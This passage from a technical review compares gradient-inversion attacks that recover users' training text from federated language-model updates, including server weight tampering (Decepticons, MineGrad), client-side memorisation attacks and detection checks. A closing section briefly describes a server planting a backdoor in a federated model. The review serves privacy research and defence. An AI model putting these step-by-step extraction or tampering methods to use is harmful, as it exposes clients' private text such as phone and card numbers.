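The tests used GPT-2, GPT-J (six billion parameters) and Qwen3 (eight billion). Besides CoLA and SST-2, they included IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, which the researchers cut off at 512 tokens. The scores for batches of 16 on GPT-J were:

| Dataset | GRAB | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 24.3 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| SST-2 | 22.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| IMDB | 0.9 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

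The paper labels these scores ROUGE-L, but most of the corresponding scores for smaller batches are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in its appendix, so these may be ROUGE-2 as well. Under either metric, the recovered text only partly overlaps with the original. Recovery was exact only in the easiest cases, such as batches of one or two CoLA sentences, where ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were both 100. With eight IMDB reviews per batch, ROUGE-1 was 88.4 and ROUGE-2 was 73.5, so the attack recovered most of the words but got about a quarter of the adjacent word pairs wrong.

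Small errors in the recovered text can reverse its meaning. In a batch of four, one review began "I cannot stay indifferent to Lars van Trier's films", and the attack returned "different" instead of "indifferent".

*SOMP* also plots results for batches of up to 128 IMDB reviews on GPT-J and Qwen3. It gives no score for batches of 128 and describes the output only as "meaningful text", a much weaker claim than exact recovery.

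It is unclear how far beyond the full-rank limit these tests went. GPT-2 has a width of 768, so eight reviews of just 100 tokens each would exceed the limit, and the span test should recover almost nothing. Yet in the same experiments *DAGER* scored 68.2 on ROUGE-1 for batches of eight IMDB reviews. Perhaps the reviews were much shorter than the 512-token cap, or the researchers' version of *DAGER* differed from the original.

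On Qwen3, the researchers also tested five languages without adjusting the attack to any of them:

| Language | B = 1 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 99.8 | 84.4 |
| English | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| German | 99.6 | 82.3 |
| Italian | 99.7 | 78.1 |
| French | 95.7 | 72.8 |

The attack did worse on Italian and French, possibly because the tokeniser cuts their words into more pieces, which makes the texts longer. It also worked against FedAvg on GPT-2. With a small step size, it scored 95.7 on ROUGE-1 after a client had made 20 passes over its data.

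Shrikanth and colleagues tested the attack independently and got much worse results. No public code was available, so they wrote their own version from the paper's description, and it recovered no sentence exactly in any setting. Their models were learning to predict the next token, and in that task a sentence's last token leaves no trace in the attention gradients. An attack that recovered every token but the last would count as a failure. That could account for some of the zero scores, but the result still needs explaining before anyone treats the original scores as typical.

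### TIGER: searching near a blurred subspace

*TIGER* moves dummy embeddings towards the span instead of testing tokens against a strict limit. If z̄ₗ is the vector that a dummy embedding produces at layer l, and Pₗ projects vectors onto the span of that layer's query gradient, the attack minimises

Σₗ ‖ uₗ − Pₗuₗ ‖², where uₗ = z̄ₗ / ‖z̄ₗ‖

Dividing by the vector's length prevents the search from reaching a distance of zero by shrinking the vector to zero. The sum covers the first 15 layers. Noise disturbs each layer's span, but the correct token should still be fairly close to all 15 spans, which is unlikely for a wrong token.

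On a decoder, the attack recovers one token at a time from left to right. The first position is the hardest because the opening tokens of all the texts in the batch fit equally well, so the search may find the same one repeatedly. A penalty steers each new search away from openings already found. Removing the penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 54.9 to 32.0 on noisy batches of four.

On an encoder, the attack has to optimise the whole batch together, and several dummy texts can become copies of one real text. A second term counters this by requiring the dummy vectors to jointly cover every direction in the observed span. Without it, ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4, and in three of ten batches all four reconstructions resembled the same original.

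### Results on noisy and rounded gradients

To simulate imprecise gradients, the researchers added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every gradient entry. They chose values of σ well below those that harmed training. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 on questions about invented facts, its accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01. The table gives ROUGE-1 on Gemma 3 for 16-token passages from Wikipedia.

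| Batch size | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.00005 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 54.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

*DAGER* scored zero at every non-zero noise level, but the researchers kept its original first-layer tolerance. A looser tolerance might have let it recover some tokens.

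The scores near 99 mean the recovered text is almost exact. For single passages without noise, the score of 98.8 corresponds to about two wrong tokens across the ten passages tested. ROUGE-L was usually within a point or two of ROUGE-1, so the tokens were also in the right order. The scoring leaves out each passage's last token, so a perfect score would cover all but that token.

The lowest scores may mean very little. On the encoder EmbeddingGemma, *TIGER* scored 60.3 on batches of 16 without noise, but 22.3 with noise of σ = 0.00001. LAMP, which had failed on this model even without noise, scored 22.9. Common words probably account for most of the overlap in scores this low, so the 19.4 in the table above is weak evidence of a leak.

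For a given number of tokens, the attack on Gemma 3 did better with fewer, longer texts. With σ at 0.00005, it scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens and 39.7 on eight passages of 16. With one long text, the attacker has only one opening token to find, and each correct token helps find the next.

Rounding the gradients weakened the attack much less. Many systems store gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. With bfloat16 gradients and batches of four, ROUGE-1 fell from 99.1 to 94.5 on Gemma 3 and from 72.2 to 65.5 on EmbeddingGemma, while *DAGER* again dropped to zero. Rounding gradients to save bandwidth therefore gives a client little protection.

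*TIGER* tested its attack on gradients with added noise, but it left out the step in DP-SGD that clips each example's gradient before adding noise, and it did not calculate a privacy guarantee. Its claim to the first successful reconstructions from federated learning defended by differential privacy is therefore too strong.

### How the two attacks compare

| | SOMP | TIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker must know | Batch size | Batch size and the length of every text |
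| Largest batch tested | 128 reviews | 8 passages on a decoder, 16 on an encoder |
| Main cost | Beam search and one gradient per candidate | 500 searches of 3,000 steps each, repeated for every token on a decoder |
| Fails when | The true texts don't reach the candidate list | The number of tokens approaches the model's width |

With GPT-2 on a consumer graphics card, SOMP took 11 to 22 minutes for 16 IMDB reviews, depending on the beam width, and DAGER took 19 minutes. TIGER ran on an H200, a data-centre processor. It needs almost 200 million update steps for a batch of eight 16-token passages, although the processor can run many searches in parallel.

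Neither attack has been shown to handle both problems together. SOMP was tested with noise only on single texts with GPT-2, where its ROUGE-1 fell to 78.1 at σ = 0.00001 and 26.7 at σ = 0.0001. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma 3, because the same σ does more damage to a model with smaller gradients. TIGER used at most 128 tokens on Gemma 3, whose width is 2,560, so its decoder tests stayed far below the full-rank limit.

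*FedSpy-LLM* adds the distance from the span as a penalty to ordinary gradient matching. Its tests froze the embedding table, so the attack had to recover the words from the gradients of other layers. On GPT-2 with 64 film reviews per batch, it scored 36.5 on ROUGE-1 and 29.1 on ROUGE-2, while *DAGER* recovered nothing. At full rank the penalty is zero for every vector, so any recovery must come from the gradient matching. The paper's scores need some caution because, for batches of 16 CoLA sentences, it gives *DAGER* a perfect ROUGE-2 of 100 but a ROUGE-L of 63.7, although two texts that share every word pair are nearly always identical.

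### Subtracting sentences to uncover others

In November 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues reported exact recovery beyond the model's width. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, their attack subtracts the gradients of the texts it has found, but it then generates new candidates from what remains, so it can find sentences missing from the first list. In a test with 128 short film reviews and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100.

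The attack exceeds the usual limit by using the first feed-forward layer, which is typically four times as wide as the model. In Pythia and GPT-J, this layer's input at each position depends only on the token there. The attacker can therefore compute the layer's response to every token in the vocabulary, then solve linear equations to separate each token's contribution to the gradient. The solution is unique only if the batch contains no more distinct tokens than the layer has units. A repeated token counts only once, but the information from its different contexts is then combined.

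When a batch held up to four times as many tokens as the model's width, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly. The token count assumes that every sentence reaches the length cap, so the true ratio may be lower. The attack recovers a much smaller share of larger batches. Of 512 sentences capped at 16 tokens each, it recovered between 42 and 76, depending on the dataset. The attack stops if a pass finds no sentence it can verify, because it then has nothing to subtract.

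It also does not tolerate noise. Its check on each candidate sentence allows errors of only a fraction of a percent. In the test that had yielded 100 exact sentences, every tested level of Gaussian noise reduced the number to zero.

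## Text recovery from low-rank adapter updates

Few clients can train a large model in full. LLaMA-2 7B has 6.74 billion weights, so a full update is about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Federated fine-tuning therefore often freezes the pre-trained model and trains a small add-on. A common choice is the low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices added alongside a frozen weight matrix. Every client already has the frozen model, so the clients and server exchange only the adapters.

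*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) cites earlier suggestions that low-rank adapter updates also protect privacy better because they reveal fewer numbers. Against a server that only observes the updates, this protection depends mostly on the adapter's rank and how much text is in the batch.

### What an adapter's gradient contains

The usual notation writes a token's vector as a column x. The frozen matrix W has d rows and d columns. The adapter adds the product of two matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, d columns):

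y = (W + BA)x

The rank r is much smaller than d. The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, B maps them back to d numbers, and training changes only A and B.

Let gᵢ be the output gradient at token i, and let G = Σᵢ gᵢxᵢᵀ be the gradient that the client would have sent for W. With vectors written as columns, each row of G is a mixture of the token vectors. The adapter's gradients are

∂L/∂A = BᵀG  and  ∂L/∂B = GAᵀ

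For d = 4,096 and rank 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together. W has 16,777,216, or 128 times as many. Rank-16 adapters on all four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in all 32 layers of LLaMA-2 7B would together have exactly as many entries as one full matrix.

Low-rank adapter updates give the attacker much less information than full gradients. The embedding table and position vectors are frozen, so the attacker can no longer use their gradients to find which words are in the batch or how long the longest text is. The attacker also sees only 16 mixtures of token vectors from a matrix whose full gradient could have supplied up to 4,096.

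But each row of A's gradient is still a mixture of full-width token vectors. The attacker also has the frozen model, so they can compute the vector that any candidate token would produce, which is all the span test requires. Freezing even helps the attacker in one respect, because the vectors that enter the first layer never change during training, so the total change in A after several local steps is still a mixture of those same vectors.

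### When the batch has more tokens than the rank

In the small example of the span test, the two tokens had the embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the full gradient contained three mixtures of them: (1, 1, 2), (2, −1, 1) and (1, 2, 3). If the client uses a rank-2 adapter whose B picks out the first two mixtures, those two still span the plane that contains both embeddings, so the test still works. With a rank-1 adapter, the attacker might receive only (1, 1, 2). Both real embeddings then fail the test because neither is a multiple of that vector, and the false candidate (1, 1, 2) passes.

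With adapter updates, too much text therefore makes the real tokens fail the test, whereas with a full gradient it makes every candidate pass.

A looser test might still find some of the tokens. If embeddings were random, a rank-16 adapter and a batch of 64 tokens would leave about a quarter of the squared length of each batch token's embedding inside the span, compared with 0.4% for a token not in the batch. Trained embeddings are not random, but this suggests that recovery should decline gradually above the limit.

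The next table shows how much text fits under the limit when d is 4,096.

| Rank | Adapter entries per matrix | Share of the full matrix | Texts of 10 tokens | Texts of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% | 1 | 0 |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 6 | 3 |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% | 25 | 12 |
| No adapter | 16,777,216 | 100% | 409 | 204 |

An attacker could in principle raise these limits. The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same token vectors, so if all three have adapters, their gradients together could provide up to 3r mixtures. If a client trains on the same batch in several rounds, each round would also provide new mixtures, because B changes between rounds.

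The first rounds are an exception. Training normally starts with B at zero so that the adapter initially has no effect. BᵀG is then also zero, so A's gradient contains no information about the text. B's gradient is nonzero but contains only the compressed vectors Ax.

### DAGER with adapters of rank 256

*DAGER* handles adapters by running its span test on A's gradient instead of the full query gradient. Because A's gradient is zero when training begins, the researchers first trained LLaMA-3.1 8B for three epochs on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They then attacked batches of four reviews with rank-256 adapters, using only the updates a passive server would see, and scored about 94 to 95 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

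Four reviews contain about 84 words on average, well under the 256-token limit, so the limit probably doesn't explain the few missing points. Perhaps B had not yet moved far enough from zero to give A's gradient its full rank.

The choice of rank matters more. *DAGER* describes 256 as standard for LLaMA-2, whereas Sami and colleagues put typical ranks between 1 and 64. At a rank of 64, the same four reviews would usually exceed the limit. Sami and colleagues also ran the attack on 16-token texts from Yahoo Answers. Its reconstructions became much worse once the rank fell below 16, as expected from the limit.

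### UTR: bottleneck adapters

*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (January 2026) presents UTR, an attack that a passive server can carry out. It targets bottleneck adapters, which are small networks placed between the layers of the frozen model. In each adapter, a linear layer with ReLU units reduces the dimension of each vector, and a second linear layer expands the result. The researchers say the attack does not carry over directly to other kinds of add-on, which would include LoRA.

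Bottleneck adapters give the attacker two advantages. Their first layer has a bias, and one adapter sits directly after the embedding table, so it receives each token's embedding before attention has mixed in anything else. The attack has four steps:

1. For each unit in that adapter's first layer, divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient. The result is a mixture of the embeddings that switched the unit on.
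2. Test every embedding in the vocabulary against the span of these mixtures. The tokens that pass form an unordered word list.
3. Build sentences from the list by beam search, discarding any that repeat a word immediately, break a grammar rule or make too little sense according to a separate language model.
4. Run the remaining candidates through the model and test the resulting vectors against the span of the next adapter's gradient.

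In the main tests, the bottleneck was half as wide as the model, or 640 units on GPT-2 Large. The bottleneck on Qwen2.5-7B is about three times as wide as that. The table shows ROUGE-1 for large batches.

| Dataset | Model | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CoLA | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
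| Rotten Tomatoes | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The attack fails on large batches of reviews with GPT-2 Large, and the likelier cause is the narrower bottleneck. The researchers suggest it fails because each position attends only to earlier ones, but this is also true of Qwen2.5-7B, another decoder. They prove that the attack can identify at most as many tokens as the bottleneck has units, and in 1,280 trials on CoLA the number it identified stayed slightly below that limit.

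Some of the perfect scores are hard to reconcile with this limit. A batch of 128 CoLA sentences has about 1,000 words. Repeated words may count only once towards the word list, but the fourth step uses vectors that depend on context, so each repetition normally counts again. A loose tolerance may explain the scores. When the researchers required candidates to lie very close to the span, recovery collapsed on large batches, and a looser requirement prevented this. This would be expected if the real vectors lay slightly outside the span. A grammar filter also did not hurt recovery on CoLA, which is surprising because the dataset includes ungrammatical sentences.

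These results provide little evidence about small adapters. When the bottleneck is half the model's width, the adapter's two matrices together have as many entries as a full d × d matrix. Recovery got worse when the researchers narrowed the bottleneck. They also used only the first two transformer layers of each model, partly because the whole model would not fit on their graphics card.

The comparison with older attacks also needs caution. Many of the scores listed for LAMP are identical to those *DAGER* reported for full gradients, so they don't show how LAMP performs on adapters.

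### FedSpy-LLM: matching gradients inside the span

*FedSpy-LLM* (April 2026) attacks LoRA and bottleneck adapters, again with a server that only observes. As with full gradients, it combines gradient matching with a penalty on dummy embeddings that leave the span. For adapters, it adds a second penalty on the part of each dummy embedding that lies in the null space, the directions the gradient carries no information about.

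As described, the two penalties seem to measure nearly the same thing, since any component outside the span is in the null space. They should help when the batch has fewer tokens than the rank. With more tokens, the real embeddings lie partly outside the span, so both penalties pull the search away from them.

The recovered tokens have no reliable order, so a second stage fills the positions from left to right. The attacker tries each token in the first position, computes the gradient of that one-token text, and keeps the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's. With that token fixed, the attacker tries the remaining ones in the second position, and so on.

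The gradient of a correct beginning is one part of the total gradient, so the two should point in roughly the same direction. They may not if the later tokens' contributions point strongly the other way, and the attack never goes back to correct an early mistake. The method also relies on next-token prediction, so an attacker targeting a classifier must first convert the task to that form.

The researchers tested two adapter methods designed for federated learning. SLoRA is a version of LoRA with a better initialization, and FedAdapter uses bottleneck adapters that grow during training. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for batches of four CoLA sentences, which average about eight words each.

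| Model | Attack | All weights trained | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | *DAGER* | 90.3 / 85.6 | 61.2 / 24.2 | 39.1 / 15.8 |
| BERT | *FedSpy-LLM* | 91.6 / 90.1 | 72.5 / 42.1 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| GPT-2 | *DAGER* | 100 / 100 | 58.2 / 34.2 | 45.3 / 31.8 |
| GPT-2 | *FedSpy-LLM* | 94.3 / 91.2 | 61.9 / 40.3 | 45.7 / 33.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | *DAGER* | 100 / 100 | 48.7 / 31.2 | 38.1 / 24.3 |
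| LLaMA-2 7B | *FedSpy-LLM* | 96.6 / 93.1 | 55.7 / 36.3 | 41.1 / 30.0 |

Both attacks fail to recover a large part of the text when adapters are used. On decoders, *FedSpy-LLM* scores only slightly higher than the other attack, and with FedAdapter on GPT-2 the two score nearly the same. Gradient matching without the span does far worse. On GPT-2 with SLoRA, LAMP scores 13.6 on ROUGE-1 and TAG scores 11.3.

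The search does not depend on a particular architecture. It was also tested on T5, an encoder-decoder model, apparently using full gradients. Its ROUGE-1 score was 59.9 for batches of 16 CoLA sentences and 21.4 for batches of 128.

### MineGrad: one token per row

MineGrad (August 2026) works at a rank of 4, but only for a malicious server, which must alter both the pre-trained model and the adapters before the client trains. The server arranges for each row of A's gradient to contain almost nothing but the token at one chosen position. (Sami and colleagues swap the names of the two matrices, so in their notation the tokens appear in the columns of B.)

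The server makes these changes:

1. It gives each position its own pair of coordinates and sets them to 100 and −100 in that position's vector. Word embeddings normally stay between −1 and 1, so these values stand out.
2. It sets the weights of every transformer block except the last so that token vectors pass through unchanged.
3. In each adapter it uses, it sets A to zero and puts a single 1 in each column of B, at a coordinate belonging to the position it wants to read. This reverses the usual starting point, in which B is zero and A's gradient vanishes.
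4. It makes the last block average all the token vectors, and connects the classifier to the marked coordinates so that the loss depends on them.

The layer-normalisation step then does most of the work. It divides every number in a vector by the vector's overall spread, so a small change at one coordinate, q, also alters the value at another, p, by an amount proportional to the product of the two. If p and q are the pair belonging to the chosen position, the matching row of A's gradient is approximately

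constant · Σᵢ xᵢ[p] · xᵢ[q] · xᵢ

The product xᵢ[p] · xᵢ[q] is about −10,000 for the token at the chosen position and at most about 1 in magnitude for every other token, so the row is almost exactly a multiple of the chosen token's vector. The attacker rescales the row, subtracts the known position vector and looks up the word.

An adapter of rank r yields r tokens, so an attacker uses adapters in several blocks to recover more. In the main tests, rank-4 adapters in four blocks yielded all 16 tokens of a text. On 100 single texts from each of five datasets, the attack scored 100 on ROUGE-L for BERT-base and both sizes of RoBERTa, a BERT variant, and 91 to 94 for BERT-large. On GPT-2 it recovered more than 99% of the tokens. Lowering the rank gives little protection here, since rank-2 adapters spread over several blocks did as well as one rank-16 adapter in a single block.

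Longer texts were harder to recover. For 32-token texts from Yahoo Answers, the attack on RoBERTa-base recovered 79% of the tokens, with a ROUGE-L of 77. Replacing the model's word embeddings with more widely spaced ones improved the attack's results.

With several texts in a batch, each row gives the average embedding of the words at one position across the texts. The server can randomize the word embeddings beforehand so that this average resembles the words that went into it more than any others. On Yahoo Answers, this identified 99.7% of the tokens in batches of 8 and 45.9% in batches of 64. These figures count words found at each position, and an attacker would still have to work out which words belong to the same text.

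The attack can also fail to recover any text. The altered classifier assigns a probability of 1 to one class, so the gradient is zero if the client's text belongs to that class. The server then has to pick another class and try again in the next round.

### Whether adapters protect the text

The table compares one main setting from each attack, with a second for UTR to show where it fails. Scores are ROUGE-1, except for MineGrad's, which is ROUGE-L.

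| Attack | Adapter | Model | Batch size | Length of each text | Score | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | LoRA, rank 256 | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4 | about 21 words | 94–95 | Watches |
| UTR | Bottleneck, 640 units | GPT-2 Large | 32 | about 21 words | 100 | Watches |
| UTR | Bottleneck, 640 units | GPT-2 Large | 64 | about 21 words | 0 | Watches |
| *FedSpy-LLM* | SLoRA | LLaMA-2 7B | 4 | about 8 words | 55.7 | Watches |
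| MineGrad | LoRA, rank 4 | RoBERTa-base | 1 | 16 tokens | 100 | Alters model and adapters |

All four papers agree that the size of the adapter limits what the span of its gradient can reveal. Their results for *DAGER* on adapters appear to conflict. *DAGER* reports scores of 94 to 95 in its own test, *FedSpy-LLM* measured scores between 38 and 61 for it, and the paper on UTR reports that *DAGER* fails completely when the attention layers are frozen.

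Differences in set-up can account for most of this. In the UTR tests, the clients trained bottleneck adapters and sent no attention gradients, which the attack needs. The comparison in *FedSpy-LLM* does not list ranks beside the scores, but four CoLA sentences contain roughly 40 tokens, and a rank below 40 would explain partial recovery. The researchers also attacked at randomly chosen points in training, and any early attack, made while B was still close to zero, would have lowered the average.

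A low rank therefore limits how much text a server can recover if it only observes the updates. At rank 16, the span test should exactly recover at most about one short sentence, and at rank 64 about three film reviews. Above these limits some text still leaks, since a ROUGE-1 of 56 means that the attacker has more than half the words. The protection is a side effect of saving bandwidth, and nobody has proved how much an attacker could learn by combining several adapters or rounds. A client that raises the rank to 256 for accuracy loses most of this protection, and a server that tampers with the model can bypass it even at rank 2.

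## Attacks that alter the model, and attacks by other clients

A passive server can recover only what an ordinary model's gradient reveals, but a malicious server can send the client weights that keep the tokens separate in the gradient. A client attacking another client sees only the shared model, which secure aggregation doesn't hide.

### How altered weights keep tokens apart

Fowl and colleagues designed Decepticons for a server that can change a transformer's weights but not its architecture. The client's software confirms that the model is a standard transformer, then follows the protocol and returns an update computed on the altered weights. The attack needs only one round, and the server can send ordinary models before and after it, so an intruder or a disgruntled employee with brief access to the server could carry it out.

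The embedding table's gradient already gives the attacker a list of words. The altered weights also let the attacker recover each word's position and the text it belongs to.

Each transformer block contains a feed-forward layer, a wide linear layer whose gradient normally holds blends of many token vectors. After the alteration, every unit in these layers takes the same measurement of each token vector, but each has its own threshold and responds only to tokens that measure above it. Suppose "the", "cat" and "slept" measure 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

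| Unit's threshold | Tokens that contribute to its gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | the, cat, slept |
| 0.4 | cat, slept |
| 0.7 | slept |

Subtracting the gradient of the 0.4 unit from that of the 0.1 unit leaves only the contribution of "the". Dividing this by the corresponding difference in bias gradients gives the token's vector, as it does for a single example in a linear layer. The vector combines a word with a position, so the attacker finds the position vector that fits best, subtracts it, and matches the remainder to the word list.

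To group the tokens into texts, the server alters the attention weights so that they add part of the first token's vector to every other vector in the same text. That part serves as a tag shared by all the tokens of a text, so two texts that begin with the same word should be hard to tell apart.

This method can handle far more text than the span test, which GPT-2's width limits to fewer than 768 tokens. GPT-2's feed-forward layers have about 37,000 units in total, and each pair of neighbouring thresholds can isolate a token, though tokens that fall between the same two thresholds remain mixed together.

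### What Decepticons recovered

The tests used Wikipedia articles, with each article standing for one user, and three models: BERT, GPT-2 and a three-layer transformer of a size suited to phones. Fowl and colleagues counted a token as recovered only if it was in exactly the right position, which is stricter than ROUGE-1. The results on GPT-2 were:

| Client's text | Tokens recovered in the right position |
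|---|---|
| One text of more than 1,000 tokens | over 90% |
| One text of 512 tokens, dropout off | 93.4% |
| One text of 512 tokens, dropout on | 81.3% |
| One article of about 6,000 tokens, split into several texts | 84.1% |

Blending probably explains much of the error on the longest article. If each of 6,000 tokens were equally likely to land in any of 37,000 gaps, about 15% would share a gap with another token. For a 512-token text, the figure would be just over 1%, yet nearly 7% of tokens came out wrong, so the matching steps must also add errors.

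TAG, the passive attack that Fowl and colleagues used for comparison, dropped below 20% on the three-layer model almost as soon as the texts got longer. Decepticons also worked on updates averaged over more than 100 users contributing 32 tokens each, where it recovered almost all the words and put over half in the right position.

Errors become more obvious as the amount of text grows. With a batch of eight 128-token texts, the attack recovered the opening of an article on Egyptian gods with one wrong word in the first 20 tokens. With sixteen 512-token texts, its version of the same passage included "the gods and goddess hours thoughts in ancient final conception".

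These tests cover only FedSGD. Fowl and colleagues argue that this limitation matters little, because the server usually sets the client's step size and could make it so small that several local steps amount to one gradient. The main tests also used ReLU instead of the models' usual activation function, though results with the usual function were comparable.

Decepticons is designed to recover every text, so it recovers each one less accurately as more users contribute. Chu, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning*, assume that an attacker cares mostly about a few sensitive passages, such as those containing "my credit card number is". They alter the weights so that the transformer picks out texts with a chosen phrase and encodes those in the update. The attack only has to keep the matching texts apart, so the amount of other text matters much less. They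 report that it remains effective when an update combines an extremely large amount of user data. However, the server has to choose the phrase in advance and would presumably miss a card number that someone introduced in different words.

### A client that draws out memorised secrets

A client can also exploit what the shared model has memorised. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary FedAvg participant who cannot see other clients' gradients. The attacker knows the standard wording that comes before a secret, such as "Your verification code is", and wants to recover the secret.

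The attack relies on two observations. A shared model remembers a client's unusual text best just after a round in which that client took part, and gradually forgets it afterwards. Unusual strings such as phone numbers also change some layers much more than ordinary English does, especially the feed-forward layers near the end of the model. The attacker uses these observations as follows:

1. Save the shared model from each round, and use the pattern of weight changes to guess which rounds included clients with secrets.
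2. Exaggerate the changes in the most affected layers, which makes the model more likely to repeat the unusual text.
3. Prompt the model with the known wording and keep its three likeliest continuations.

With one victim, the attacker found 86% of the relevant rounds in step 1, and 82% of the rounds they guessed were correct. The attacker can do this after training ends. In a more active version, they also mix the exaggerated weights into the updates they send during training, which strengthens the shared model's memorization.

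Rashid and colleagues planted 200 invented secrets (phone numbers, card numbers, email addresses and street addresses) in Wikipedia text. Training ran for 700 rounds, with 20 of the 100 clients taking part in each. The table shows how many secrets the attacker recovered exactly.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client that waits until training ends | 125 | 111 | 88 |
| Client that also sends tampered updates | 137 | 124 | 95 |
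| The same, with the server's help | 142 | 139 | 110 |

The paper's headline figure of 71% is the 142 in the bottom row. To reach it, the attacker needs a server that reveals which rounds the victim joined and passes on the victim's own updates. Without that help, the best result was 137, or 69%.

Much of the leak doesn't depend on tampering. Exaggerating the weights after training improved on prompting the models from the victims' rounds by 15 to 18%, but it hardly helped on real Enron emails. The active version did better on the emails, and with the server's help it recovered 80 of 125 sensitive passages. Repetition probably contributed, since more than half of those passages occurred at least twice in the data. In the tests with planted secrets, the researchers inserted each secret 1, 10 or 50 times.

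Rashid and colleagues also ran Decepticons on the planted secrets. It recovered 137 with GPT-2 and 42 with BERT, so a client working alone came close to a malicious server on one model and did better on the other. But Decepticons requires no knowledge of what the victim wrote, whereas the client attack requires the words around each secret and finds only text that the model has memorised. Encrypting the individual updates barely affected the client attack, which recovered 64 of the Enron passages on GPT-2 with encryption and 67 without.

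### A client that subtracts its own contribution

The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues does invert gradients, and the client that carries it out never departs from the protocol. It keeps the shared model from two consecutive rounds and divides the difference by the step size, which gives the average gradient of all c participating clients. Then it removes its own part:

average of the others = (c · average of all − own gradient) / (c − 1)

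Suppose there are four clients, including the attacker. If the average gradient for one weight is 0.5 and the attacker's own is 0.2, the other three average (4 × 0.5 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.6. The attacker repeats this for every weight and treats the result as the gradient of one large batch, from which it recovers sentences by repeated subtraction. The average doesn't show which client wrote a sentence, although the sentence's content might.

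In the test where the attack recovered 100 of 128 film reviews, four clients had 32 reviews each. Each review had up to 16 tokens, so the gradient covered at most 2,048 tokens, or 2.7 times the model's width. The attack also recovered names, phone numbers and a street address exactly from a similar mix of 128 Enron texts. In the smallest tests, with 32 sentences of up to eight tokens each, it recovered over 90% of the sentences in about a minute.

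The total amount of text limits the attack more than the number of clients does. With 512 reviews of up to eight tokens, recovery was between 40 and 44% whether the researchers reached that total by adding clients or by adding reviews per client. Shrikanth and colleagues tested totals of 256 to 65,536 tokens, and the number of sentences recovered fell towards zero as the total grew relative to the model's width.

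The attack's success also depends on the model. The full attack works on Pythia and GPT-J, where each block's attention and feed-forward layers process the same input in parallel. GPT-2 and most other transformers run these layers one after the other. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack exactly recovered only 38 of 2,208 sentences across twelve tests, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

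The way the server applies the averaged update can also block the attack. FedAdam, a variant of FedAvg, rescales each number in the update separately. In the first round this leaves little more than the sign of each number, and the attack recovered nothing. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack adapted to FedAdam might still succeed.

The attacker also has to receive two models in a row. A hospital in a small federation does so routinely, but a phone that takes part only once does not.

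### Whether a client would notice an altered model

Guo and colleagues dismiss attacks by malicious servers as impractical because clients can detect the tampering. Decepticons gives many units in a layer identical weights and makes some weights unusually large, and Fowl and colleagues accept that a client looking for these signs would find them. They still consider inspection unreliable because a server could add a little noise or choose less extreme weights, and clients' checks would always lag behind the latest attack.

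Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that such attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. With their detector, the client takes five short training steps on 128 of its own examples and checks for abnormal changes in the layers that attacks usually target. This takes less than a second. On an altered image classifier, the detector's measure of abnormality reached nearly 100 billion after one step, compared with less than 4,000 throughout normal training. The attack in this test was crude, and an earlier detector also caught it.

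Subtler attacks exist for images. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined four that had been presented as stealthy and concluded that clients can detect them in two ways. A client can check for weights that ordinary training would almost never produce, such as near-identical units or thresholds in perfect order. It can also run the new model on its own data and compare the losses with those of the model it last trained. This second check works because a model altered to leak data tends to perform much worse at its original task.

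Both checks should work against Decepticons, at least in its published form. Its feed-forward units are copies of one another with ordered thresholds, and noise small enough to preserve the attack would probably leave them suspiciously similar. *MineGrad* should be even easier to spot because it depends on abnormally large values. However, Wang and Li only suggest extending inspection to the attention layers that Decepticons alters, and the attacks that Carletti and colleagues studied all target images. It is still unclear how well these checks would work against a text attack designed to evade them.

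In the closest test on a language model, *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a server tampers in a different way, by planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger) in a federated question-answering model. Clients compared each new model with the previous one and found that the tampered model had changed two to three times as much as usual. The paper warns that a server could avoid detection by keeping its changes small. This would be harder with Decepticons, which has to overwrite weights throughout the model.

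A phone joining for the first time also has no earlier model to compare with the new one. In the first rounds of training from scratch, even an unaltered model predicts badly.

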